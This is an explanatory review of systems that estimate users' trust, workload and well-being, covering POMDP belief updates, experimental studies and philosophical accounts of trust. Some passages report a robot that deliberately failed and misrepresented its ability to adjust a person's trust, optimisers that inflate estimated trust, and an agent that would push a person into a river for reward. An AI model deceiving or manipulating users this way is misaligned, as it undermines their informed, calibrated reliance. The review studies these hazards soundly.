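# Modelling Users' Trust and Well-Being in Human-Facing AI Systems

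## Automation that estimates the state of its user

Human-aware automation chooses its actions partly based on an estimate of its user's mental state. Engineers have developed it for vehicles, robots and decision aids, so far mostly in laboratories and simulators. It usually estimates the user's trust in the system or their workload, and in some recent work, their well-being.

*Toward Informed AV Decision-Making* (Zahedi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) builds a model from a simple case in which a self-driving scooter meets an oncoming delivery robot on a narrow pavement, with room for only one of them to pass. No traffic rule settles who gives way. The scooter can stop and lose a few seconds, or drive on and make the robot wait. Some riders would let the robot through and others are in a hurry, and what the scooter does may raise or lower its rider's trust. The model estimates the rider's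 trust and well-being, and both estimates affect the scooter's choice.

An ordinary controller would work from positions, speeds and travel time. A human-aware one also uses at least one number about the rider, which is harder to obtain. Trust is a latent variable, meaning that no sensor measures it directly, so the software has to infer it from things that sensors can measure, such as whether the rider takes over the controls. The result is a belief, which is a probability distribution over the variable's possible values. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current belief, and a reward is the number that the designer wants the policy to maximize over time.

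Two of these terms can mislead. "Belief" here means the machine's set of probabilities, whereas psychologists who write about trust use it for what the user thinks of the machine. This engineering literature uses "cognitive state" loosely, for any changing condition of the user's mind that affects behaviour or experience, including feelings. In *Enabling Human-Aware Autonomy Through Cognitive Modeling and Feedback Control*, Jain, Reid and colleagues (2023) count trust and workload as cognitive factors. Zahedi and colleagues add well-being, which few psychologists would call cognitive without qualification.

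### From plant operators to chatbots

Researchers studied trust in machines long before anyone tried to make a machine estimate it. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See credit Thomas Sheridan with suggesting in 1975 that trust might shape how people deal with automation, as it shapes how they deal with one another. Field reports gave the idea some support. Shoshana Zuboff described paper mills in the 1980s where operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation. Laboratory experiments followed, often with a simulated factory. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. Operators divided the work between automatic and manual control, and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own skill. In 1996 Muir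 and Moray published two similar experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II*, and found that operators' trust ratings mostly followed how competent they thought the automation was.

In that work, researchers used the trust figure to explain when people hand control to a machine and when they take it back. For the machine itself to use the figure, it had to get it without asking the person. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass point out in their 2020 survey, *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, that questionnaires keep interrupting the task. They distinguish offline models, which predict trust from values a designer sets in advance, from online models, which estimate it from data collected during use. As one online example, they cite Xu and Dudek's 2015 model, which infers a person's trust in a robot from the robot's recent performance and how often the person intervenes. Xu and Dudek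 trained a separate version for each person. Hussein and colleagues also found that few groups had used such models to improve the interaction, and that most had only shown that a model could reproduce the data.

Driving has since become one of the main settings. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) applies state estimation to conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves under set conditions and return control to the driver when those conditions end. Chatbots came later, from a different line of research. Lee and See already mention affective computing, the proposal that computers should sense and respond to their users' emotions. They also cite experiments in which dominant users tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". A chatbot could choose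 its phrasing in the same way by inferring its user's temperament or mood from their messages instead of from control inputs.

### How one observation changes the estimate

Suppose the scooter's rider can press a button to override it. The numbers here are invented. Trust is either high or low, and the software initially gives each a probability of 0.50. A rider with high trust overrides the scooter in 10% of encounters, and a rider with low trust does so in 60%. The rider presses the button at the first delivery robot.

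Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how strongly it predicted what then happened. High trust together with an override had a probability of 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05. Low trust together with an override had a probability of 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. High trust therefore accounts for 0.05 out of a total of 0.35:

P(high trust, given an override) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) ≈ 0.14

One press lowers the estimated probability that the rider has high trust from 0.50 to 0.14, and a second would lower it to about 0.03. A high-trust rider leaves the scooter alone 90% of the time and a low-trust rider 40% of the time, so a quiet encounter is weaker evidence than a press, and the estimate recovers more slowly than it falls. If the rider's trust stays fixed, it takes three quiet encounters in a row after the first press to bring the probability back above one half.

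How far a press lowers the belief depends on the gap between the 10% and the 60%. Riders also press the button because they are late or enjoy steering. If a high-trust rider pressed it in half of all encounters, one press would lower the belief only to 0.45. Lee and See note that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation also affect what people do. A model that omits these causes will misattribute their effects to trust.

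*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) estimates these rates from an online game in which players searched buildings for gunmen. In total, 221 people played, and the researchers kept the data of 196. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and its advice was right 70% of the time. The researchers assumed two hidden levels of trust and used an algorithm to find the probabilities that best fitted the players' choices. In the fitted model, a player with high trust follows the advice 97.87% of the time, a player with low trust rejects it 99.71% of the time, and a new player has high trust with a probability of 0.87. One rejected recommendation would therefore lower the belief in high trust to about 0.13, leaving aside any change in trust that the recommendation itself caused. The rates are so close to 100% that "high trust"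 in this model means little more than "followed the advice just now". The hidden state is mostly useful for forecasting, because the model also contains probabilities for how trust shifts from one building to the next.

The scooter needs such a forecast too, because its actions affect the rider. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the scooter yields, a high-trust rider stays at high trust with a probability of 0.90 and a low-trust rider moves to high trust with a probability of 0.20. The estimated probability of high trust was 0.14 after the first override, so yielding raises it to 0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.20, or about 0.30. If the corresponding probabilities for driving on are 0.70 and 0.05, the estimate stays at about 0.14.

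Forecast and correction combine into one formula, which Akash and colleagues use in this form:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b and b′ are the old and new beliefs, s and s′ are the user's state before and after the machine's action a, and o is what the machine then observes. The sum on the right is the forecast, and the factor in front of it corrects the forecast using the new evidence. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one. The software repeats the calculation at every encounter and needs to store only the latest belief.

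### Choosing an action when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, combines this updating with a choice of action. "Partially observable" means that some of the state is hidden. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The table compares the scooter example with the building search.

| Part of the POMDP | Scooter (invented) | Building search |
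|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The rider's trust, high or low | The player's trust and workload, each high or low |
| Action | Yield or drive on | Show little, some or much of the robot's evidence |
| Observation | Override or no override | Whether the player follows the advice, and how quickly |
| Reward | Minus the seconds lost | Minus the seconds lost to searching, injury and hesitation |

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) divides the state into an observable part, which describes the world around the robot, and a hidden part, which is the person's trust. The person's decision to take over from the robot is evidence about that trust.

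To see how a POMDP leads to a decision, suppose that stopping for the robot delays the scooter by 3 seconds. After yielding, the belief in high trust is 0.30, so the chance of an override at the next encounter is 45%. After driving on, the belief is 0.14 and the chance is 53%. Yielding therefore lowers the chance of an override by about 8 percentage points. If the reward is measured in seconds and only the next encounter matters, yielding is the better choice when the penalty for an override is more than about 38 seconds. A full solution also includes later encounters and gives later rewards less weight through a discount factor. Akash and colleagues set theirs at 0.9375, so the fifteenth and last building in a mission counted for a little over a third as much as the first.

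The computation needed to solve a POMDP exactly grows exponentially with the number of actions and observations, so Akash and colleagues used an approximation called Q-MDP, which values each action as if the hidden state would become visible immediately afterwards. This makes the computation manageable, but it ignores the value of what the user's reaction to an action would reveal. Actions that reveal more about the user may be useful when the system has little information about a new user.

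### Tracking and optimising

In the calculation above, the reward counted only seconds, but the scooter's estimate of trust still affected its choice. Suppose the reward is instead the probability of high trust, while the estimate, the way it is updated and all the probabilities stay the same. Yielding then scores 0.30 and driving on scores 0.14, so the scooter yields, however much time an override or the stop takes.

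Tracking means estimating a user's state without making its value a goal. Optimising means choosing actions to raise the estimated value. The same research group, and the same software, can do both. Zahedi and colleagues, for example, use one model of a scooter's rider to work out separate policies for the scooter. One maximises the rider's well-being, another maximises trust, and a third balances the well-being of the rider and of others against the downside of stopping.

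When a tracking system estimates its user's state wrongly, the harm shows up as worse results on whatever the reward does measure, which for the scooter would be lost time. An optimising system has no such outside check, because its estimate is also its score. Suppose a designer moves the override button out of riders' easy reach but leaves the model's press rates at 10% and 60%. Riders press the button less, and the software counts each encounter without a press as a sign of trust. Two such encounters raise the belief from 0.50 to 0.84, although no rider has come to trust the scooter more.

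A policy that tracks trust can also change it. In the building search, the policy raises and lowers trust even though its reward has no term for trust. Players who wrongly accepted advice to wear light armour risked a 20-second injury penalty, so when their trust was estimated as very likely high, the policy showed more of the robot's evidence to help them catch its errors. Players who wrongly accepted advice to wear heavy armour lost only 4 seconds, and in that case the policy that weighted correct and quick decisions equally acted to raise trust. The gain was modest, since the adaptive policies fell between constant high detail and constant low detail on both correctness and speed. They gave the designer a choice of trade-offs but did not improve both measures.

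Chen and colleagues' *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that cleared a table with a person. The robot was rewarded for team performance and modelled the person's trust as a hidden state. It moved low-risk objects first, which built trust, and sometimes deliberately failed in order to adjust the person's trust. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that maximising trust alone does not always give the best performance, and the result supports that. However, the robot also misrepresented its ability to the person in pursuit of a reward that did not include the person's trust.

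A stricter design lets the machine respond to a user's state but does not reward it for changing that state. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates this with a person standing on a short path beside a river. An agent that only maximises its reward pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. The stricter design scores the agent's plans as if nothing the agent did could move the person. The agent then takes the long way round while the person is on the short path, but uses the short path if the person is already off it.

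Under this design, the scooter would value each action as though the rider's trust stayed at its present level. A belief that trust is low could still lead it to slow down early and make room for a likely override. But the value of yielding would no longer include the 8-point drop in overrides that it causes, and in the invented example, where the reward is measured only in seconds, the scooter would drive on.

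## The argument that a system needs an explicit model of its user

A designer could leave out the probabilities and updates described above and build an ordinary controller. The case for including them rests on four premises:

1. The result of using a system depends on what its user does and undergoes.
2. What users do and undergo depends on mental states that vary between people and over time.
3. A machine cannot read these states off directly.
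4. A system with an explicit estimate of them acts better than one without.

An estimate is explicit if it is a separate, named quantity in the software whose value someone can look up. If the first three premises are true, such an estimate would contain useful information. Finding out whether that information improves anything requires an experiment in which people use the system with and without the estimate.

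### What users do, and how far a machine can tell why

The first premise is easy to accept for any machine that gives advice. In the building search that Akash and colleagues ran, a player lost 23 seconds by following a mistaken recommendation to wear light armour and 7 seconds by ignoring it. The premise is weaker where users have nothing to decide. Passengers on a driverless train cannot override it, so the premise rests only on what happens to them, which matters to a designer only if the goal includes their comfort or well-being.

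There is good evidence that behaviour depends on changeable mental states, of which trust is only one. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a Purdue University master's thesis, fitted a model to data from 340 participants and found that their decisions to rely on an autonomous system depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. Two people who trust a machine equally may therefore use it differently. Akash and colleagues modelled change over time but not differences between people. They fitted one set of probabilities to the pooled data from all players, so two players who behaved alike in the same circumstances got the same estimate.

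The third premise has two parts, since a machine might try to read a person's state from behaviour or from the body. Jain and colleagues point out that people's physical actions alone do not necessarily predict their decisions. *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness* (2023), by Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder, reports a test of how much behaviour reveals about these three states. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a task and what is likely to happen next. Fifteen people each completed 12 simulated spacecraft dockings, and at the end of each they chose a voltage setting with the help of an automated recommendation. The researchers gauged trust by how long a person took to confirm the setting, workload by how long a signal light went unanswered, and situation awareness by the share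 of required callouts the person made. These measures could not accurately predict what people then reported in questionnaires. Predictions became accurate once the researchers added information about the task or about the person's background.

Bodily signals can be hard to interpret. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) lists a classifier's workload readings for 13 trainees who completed the same five levels in order of increasing difficulty. The classifier rated four trainees as under low workload at every level and two as under high workload at every level. It gave a "high" reading to seven trainees at the easiest level but only five at the hardest. The readings alone cannot show whether people really differ that much, whether some were tense at the start and then settled in, or whether the classifier was wrong.

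### A live test with trust and workload

Akash and colleagues provide the most complete test of the fourth premise. Their robot could give three levels of explanation. At the lowest, it reported whether it had found gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. The higher levels take longer to read, because the middle one adds a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors registered, and the highest also adds seven thermal images from inside the building.

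Akash and colleagues assumed that trust affects only whether a player follows the advice and that workload affects only how long the player takes to decide, so they could fit the two halves of the model separately and with less data. In the fitted model, a response faster than about 1.19 seconds points to low workload. In most situations, the thermal images were the level most likely to turn high trust into low trust, because they helped players notice when the robot was wrong. They were also the most likely to keep a busy player's workload high.

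Whether the images are worth showing depends on how a designer weighs correct decisions against quick ones. The reward combined the two with a weight ζ between 0 and 1:

R = ζ × R(decision) + (1 − ζ) × R(response time)

Both terms are negative and count seconds lost. Akash and colleagues computed a policy for each of three values of the weight ζ. At 0.50, the policy never showed the thermal images and mostly used the middle level. At 0.91 and 0.95, the policies showed the images when high trust was very probable.

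The researchers then ran these policies live. They recruited 120 people for one online experiment and 104 for another, then excluded those with very slow responses, which left 100 and 97. Each person played three missions of 15 buildings. In the first experiment, one mission always showed the thermal images and the other two used the policies for 0.50 and 0.95. The second experiment compared the 0.91 policy with a fixed middle level and a fixed high level. The buildings and the robot were simulated, but the software updated its estimates from real people's decisions and used those estimates to choose each explanation.

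Players made better decisions under the 0.91 policy than at the fixed middle level, but they also took longer to respond. They made the best decisions when the images were always shown, but responded faster at the fixed low and middle levels. Akash and colleagues' statistical tests show that the choice of policy affected both decision quality and response time, but not that any adaptive policy beat the best fixed one.

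It is also hard to tell how much of the effect came from the estimates. The policies' choice of explanation also depended on which armour the robot was recommending and whether its previous recommendation had been right, neither of which requires a model of the player. The experiments did not test a rule that used only those two facts, or one that mixed the three levels at random, and either might have reached a similar compromise between accuracy and speed.

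*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) compared adaptive guidance with a plain checklist and a random condition. Pilots carried out preflight tasks in a virtual Black Hawk helicopter while a language model adjusted its guidance to classifiers' readings of their cognitive load. Adaptive guidance produced more periods of optimal load than either alternative, but only according to the classifier for memory, one of those the system used to adjust its guidance. Errors increased, possibly because the pilots became complacent, and completion times did not change meaningfully.

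### The Colorado life-support system

Later work at Colorado tried to adapt to the user's trust, workload and situation awareness at once. *Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Huertas, 2025) describes a system that Jacob Kintz developed for his 2024 doctoral dissertation. Participants supervised the air supply of a remote spacecraft with a simulated assistant that warned them of faults and proposed repairs. The assistant had five modes, which differed in how much it did by itself and whether it explained its advice. It switched between modes based on running estimates of the three states.

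According to Huertas, the system changed its operators' cognitive states, but the estimates had limited accuracy, possibly because the researchers had fitted the models to people whose assistant never changed mode within a trial. The training data therefore did not show how operators respond to a system that adapts. The building search had the same weakness, since Akash and colleagues fitted their model to missions with a fixed level of explanation and then used it to vary that level between buildings.

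Huertas tried to repair the estimates by adding data from 10 people whose assistant changed mode at random to the data from 14 people with the original arrangement. To test the model, Huertas fitted it to data from 17 of these 24 people and predicted the questionnaire scores of the other seven, repeating this over 100 random splits.

| State | Range of the questionnaire | Average error of the model | Average error when always guessing the middle of the scale |
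|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 12 to 84 | 8.75 | 18.19 |
| Workload | 1 to 10 | 1.74 | 2.85 |
| Situation awareness | −14 to 46 | 5.85 | 13.94 |

Compared with guessing the midpoint of the scale, the model roughly halved the error for trust and more than halved it for situation awareness. But the midpoint is a weak baseline, because if most people trust the assistant fairly well, guessing the average score would be more accurate. A stricter test would compare the model with that average, or with the same person's previous answer.

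Huertas also found that the modes were too similar, a problem that better estimates would not solve. Moving from the mode with the lowest expected workload to the one with the highest changed the model's workload score by 0.301, less than the 0.343 required for even the narrowest step on the ten-point workload scale. For trust, the model's coefficients imply a difference of less than one point on a scale that spans 72, and the average error of the trust estimate was more than ten times that difference. An assistant that detected that its operator was overloaded could therefore do very little to reduce the workload by changing mode. These figures may understate the modes' effects, because the coefficients match those of a model that also includes the operators' actions. If a mode raised workload by making people switch between displays more often, the model would count that increase as an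 effect of the switching.

The fourth premise therefore needs a condition that is usually left unstated. An estimate can improve a system's choices only if some of its actions suit some states better than others, and if those actions differ enough to matter. Huertas proposes new modes that differ more sharply. One would aim to reduce workload by giving a short warning, and another would aim to build trust by simulating the outcome of accepting or rejecting a repair.

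### Asking the user

A simpler method is to ask people what they think of a machine. Kintz and colleagues call questionnaires a possible "gold standard", and they judged their own behavioural measures by how well these predicted the answers. They object that questionnaires interrupt the user and that each answer covers only one moment.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) describes a study that relied on frequent self-reports of trust. Participants supervised a simulated swarm searching for 30 survivors and reported each change in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report, which is acceptable in a laboratory but impossible in traffic.

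A chatbot can ask much more easily, because its user is already typing answers, but it still needs a way to turn those answers into a choice of action. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from survey answers and uses them to steer a language model's responses. This matched or beat putting the same person's raw answers in the model's prompt, about 130 of them for the World Values Survey. To measure how much of the benefit was specific to the person, the researchers swapped in someone else's profile. The person-specific gain from inferred values was about five times as large as the gain from raw answers on one dataset and twice as large on another. The baseline was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might make better use of answers in its prompt.

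Asking users questions is more useful as a source of evidence for a user model than as a replacement for one. The scooter could ask its rider a question at the end of a trip and treat the reply as another observation, like a press of the override button. If the next trip is similar and the rider's mood is stable, the reply may be enough.

### When a fixed design is enough

The building search also shows how well a fixed design can do. The robot was right 70% of the time, so when it recommended light armour there was a 30% chance of gunmen. Following that advice took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour always took 7. Light armour saves time only if the player is more than 80% sure that the building is empty, and the robot's recommendation alone never justified that much confidence. A player who always wore heavy armour would have spent 7 seconds per search, compared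 with an average of 8 for a player who always followed the robot.

Players did not know the robot's failure rate. Telling them once, at the start, might have prevented many of the errors that the adaptive policy was meant to prevent, without estimating anyone's trust. The thermal images could still have helped, since a player who judged every building correctly would have averaged 5 seconds. But a fair comparison would test the adaptive system against a fixed system designed with equal care.

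*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) compared three groups of people operating robots remotely with both hands. One group had no assistance, one had fixed assistance, and one had assistance that adapted to the operator's emotional state. In the first task, the adaptive group reported fewer negative feelings than the fixed group, but the group with no assistance reported the fewest. That group also reported lower mental and physical workload at the start than either assisted group.

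Fixed designs are strongest when people react in similar ways, or when one setting is nearly best for everyone. Estimating each user's needs becomes more valuable as those needs diverge, for example if novices need explanations that slow experts down. Even then, a menu that lets users choose their own level of detail may be enough.

### Learning what works without naming a state

A machine can also go straight from observations to actions. Reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its policy according to the rewards that follow its actions, does not require an explicit estimate of trust or workload. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), people did several tasks at once in a NASA test while an agent automated part of the work. The agent with a learned policy, which used physiological data, had an average trust rating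 of 3.54, compared with 3.04 for the baseline agent. People also rated their workload lower with it, at 2.38 compared with 2.71. A learned policy can evidently do well on users' reported trust and workload, but finding out whether an explicit estimate would make it better or worse requires a separate comparison.

A machine can have a model of its user even when the state is left unnamed. Large language models form internal representations of the people they talk to without being instructed to. They learn to predict text, and what a person writes next depends partly on who that person is, so a model that picks up signs of age or education from a conversation can predict it better. These representations are in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word. Researchers look for them with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover an attribute, such as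 the user's age, from those numbers.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) shows such readings to the user. A panel beside an ordinary chat window displays the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%. The estimates change as the conversation proceeds. Users can also "pin" an attribute. For example, pinning the gender as male sets the model's confidence in it to 100%, and the chatbot then regenerates its answer.

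*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this from demographic traits to intentions. The method learns a compact representation of the user that researchers can read out and write back into the language model. When they changed the model's belief about the user's intent, they changed whether it refused the same request. The model may therefore refuse legitimate help to someone it has misjudged, without that person learning why, and may give someone who appears harmless help that it would otherwise withhold.

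Editing a model's activations can change its behaviour without showing that the model normally uses the edited feature. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examined an internal feature that separates names a model knows from names it does not. Pushing such a feature far beyond its natural range clearly changed behaviour, while setting it to a high value within that range did not. In a related test, copying the model's entire internal state at one position from a prompt with a common name into a prompt with a rare one changed accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. These features concern names rather than users, but the same doubt applies to a dashboard. If pinning "male" at 100% pushes the activations further than any real conversation would, the new answer doesn't show how the chatbot normally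 uses its guess.

An explicit model makes this investigation unnecessary. The scooter's designer can look up the estimated probability that the rider has high trust, 0.14, and trace it to one button press and two assumed press rates. If the rates are wrong, the designer can replace them. A rider who sees the estimate can say that the press had nothing to do with trust. The rider can also refuse the estimate, in which case the software deletes the variable and plans from positions and speeds. In a chatbot with a dashboard of user attributes, pinning an attribute only replaces one guess with another, and hiding the dashboard leaves the underlying activations in place. Of the abilities to inspect, correct and refuse an estimate, refusal matters most for consent and privacy and is the hardest to provide in a language model.

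These advantages depend on the label being right, which is doubtful for "high trust" in the building search.

### When a wrong model is worse than none

A system that ignores its user's state cannot misjudge it. How accurate an estimate must be depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that adapting to the user saves G seconds compared with a fixed design when the estimate is right, and loses C seconds when it is wrong. If the estimate is right with probability p, adapting pays on average only when

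p > C / (G + C)

If a mistaken adaptation does as much harm as a correct one does good, the estimate has to be right more than half the time for adapting to help overall. If it does three times as much harm, the estimate has to be right more than 75% of the time. An assistant that wrongly estimates that a pilot is overloaded and takes a task away is probably closer to the second case.

A POMDP offers some protection because it works with probabilities and can choose a safe action when the belief is near 0.50. This helps only if the probabilities are well calibrated. A model fitted under other conditions, as in the Colorado system, may assign a high probability to the wrong state, and a policy that doesn't correct for this will act on the error.

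Further adaptation during use may not correct the error either. In the reinforcement-learning study, one version of the agent kept adapting while people worked with it. Participants rated their workload at 2.99 with this version, higher than with either the agent that had stopped learning or the baseline. The researchers suggest that real-time changes made the agent less predictable. Users also form expectations about a machine, so they may have to readjust each time it adapts to them.

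## What trust is, and how it is measured

Designers have to define trust before they can estimate it accurately. Researchers disagree on the definition, and the same driver can count as trusting her car under one definition and distrusting it under another.

Engineers most often start from Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An agent can be another person or any automation that acts on the person's behalf.

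Calling trust an attitude separates it from behaviour. Lee and See use a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A rider may believe that her scooter brakes late near dogs, feel uneasy about leaving it in charge, decide to override it at the next dog, and then do so if her hands are free. Trust belongs at the second step, with attitudes, and is partly a feeling.

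Other researchers define trust as an intention or an act. When Lee and See wrote, the most widely used definition was the one Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995, which treats trust as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Some define it as the risky act itself. Lee and See object that intentions and acts have other causes too, such as workload, so anyone who defines trust as either will mistake the effects of those causes for effects of trust. Their own definition also explains why a machine has to infer trust. If trust were the act of leaving the scooter in charge, a record of when the rider pressed the override button would measure it perfectly.

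The last part of the definition, uncertainty and vulnerability, is hard to reproduce in experiments because people in a simulator have little to lose. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that 78.3% of the user studies they examined involved some element of risk. Usually participants risked points or part of their pay. Only one study used a task that was dangerous in itself, in which participants took apart vehicle batteries for recycling. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that when nothing is at stake, it is hard to say that participants showed trust at all. The players in the building search stood to lose 20 seconds, which is a small stake for drawing conclusions about drivers.

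### Four things that resemble trust

Reliance is the observable act of using a system or following its advice. A driver may rely on a lane-keeping system she distrusts because, on an unfamiliar motorway in heavy rain, she cannot steer, read the signs and deal with two fighting children at once. Another driver may trust his self-driving car completely but still take the wheel on mountain roads because he likes driving them. Software that infers trust from the controls alone would overestimate her trust and underestimate his.

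Trustworthiness is how far a system merits trust, whatever its user thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trustworthiness as a property and trust as an attitude, so a user can trust a system that doesn't merit it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted its automated navigation system after it had malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

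Self-confidence is trust in one's own ability. A driver may expect an automatic parking system to succeed nine times out of ten and still park by hand, because she hardly ever fails. When people have little confidence in either the system or themselves, neither option is comfortable. Lee and See cite a driving study in which people who distrusted automated hazard signs and doubted themselves had a higher workload.

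People can also like a system without trusting it. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's jokes but not trust it with their tax return. Liking can still lead to trust, sometimes for poor reasons. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose polished design makes visitors trust its claims, even though they know nothing about the quality of the goods.

### Trust in what, and to do what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as a relation that usually has three parts: one person trusts another to do a particular thing. Trust in a machine is also usually limited to particular tasks. A driver may trust a car to stay in its lane on a dry motorway but not to notice a cyclist at dusk.

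A single number for "trust in the car" averages over such cases. An estimate of 0.7 could describe a driver who is fairly confident in everything the car does, or one who trusts the lane-keeping completely but has little trust in the detection of cyclists. The second driver might sensibly take over when entering a city, and a system with only one number could not predict that. The single number leaves out what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. They use the term temporal specificity for how far trust follows changes in what the system can do from moment to moment.

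Trust can also rest on different grounds. Lee and See distinguish three:

- Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it.
- Process is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended.

Two riders who trust the scooter equally may react differently to the same mistake if one knows only that it has never failed before, while the other understands how its sensors work. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it is based on several grounds and can be volatile when it is based on only one.

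*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) criticizes computational models for usually reducing trust to reliability. It points out that an AI might achieve a goal by a method its user finds inexplicable, or pursue goals that do not fit the user's preferences, and that a model of reliability would miss both. In its framework, trust is tied to a "contract", a specific standard that the person expects the system to meet, and rises with the probability that the person assigns to the system meeting it. A single number may still be enough for some systems, such as a scooter that only has to decide whether to give way, but the designer should be able to say which contract the number refers to.

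### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls below it distrust. They also use the term resolution for how finely trust responds to differences in capability. Suppose people use one aid that is right 60% of the time and another that is right 90%, and rate their trust in them at 70 and 74 out of 100. They trust the better aid more, but only by 4 points for a 30-point difference in accuracy, so their resolution is poor.

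To compare trust with capability, a researcher must measure both in the same unit. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues express both as probabilities, comparing how likely the person thinks the system is to meet the contract with how likely it really is to do so. A player in the building search who expected the robot to be right 70% of the time was perfectly calibrated. But as the earlier calculation showed, light armour saves time only when a player is more than 80% sure that the building is empty. This player should therefore reject every recommendation to wear light armour, even though they expect 70% of them to be correct. A model that inferred trust from compliance would wrongly classify this player as distrustful.

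In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for using automation too much and too little. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many false alarms to designers who overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a hazard occurs on one trip in 1,000, and an alarm catches every hazard but also sounds on 2% of safe trips. There will be about 20 false alarms for each real one, so a driver who ignores them all will be right about 20 times out of 21 but will miss the real hazard.

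They also use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to how the automation affects people's performance. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so a designer or manager may be at fault for an operator's bad decision.

Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, treat the absence of misuse and disuse as a sign of calibrated trust. This sign is imperfect because people also misuse or neglect automation for reasons unrelated to trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) identifies three causes: operators may not realise they can choose between automatic and manual control, may misjudge how well each would work, or may knowingly pick the worse option. Only misjudgement looks like a failure of calibration, and even then operators may have misjudged their own skill rather than the automation.

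A trusting temperament does not make someone a careless user. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. The result surprised researchers, but it resembles findings about trust between people. People who trust readily are no more gullible than others, and in some studies they are better at judging other people's trustworthiness.

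### Trust that can be betrayed

Many philosophers would say that engineers are studying something other than trust. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a chair. A person who sits on it depends on it not to collapse and could be hurt if it did, yet many philosophers deny that this person trusts the chair.

The most influential account of how trust differs from reliance is the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her view, trusting people means relying on their good will, so relying on their habits, their fears or their wish to make money is not trust. Baier imagines a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may keep buying there because they have to eat, and they may count on new security guards to frighten poisoners away. They still rely on other shoppers not to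 poison the food, but they no longer trust them.

The difference shows when things go wrong. Baier writes that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". She recalls that Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* observes that later writers mostly forgot about being let down and made betrayal alone the mark of trust, a more demanding test than Baier's.

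Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia object to good will as a criterion for trust because people trust strangers without presuming they have any. A confidence trickster also relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers avoid the problem by counting any reliance on people that seems low in risk as trust, but others object that this erases the difference between trusting and merely relying.

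Whether automation can be trusted in Baier's sense depends on whether it can have good will. Lee and See thought it could not. They call automation's lack of intentions of its own a fundamental challenge to applying research on interpersonal trust to machines, since loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people. They offer two partial answers: designers build automation for a purpose, so it carries their intentions, and people may attribute motives to a machine anyway, especially one that speaks.

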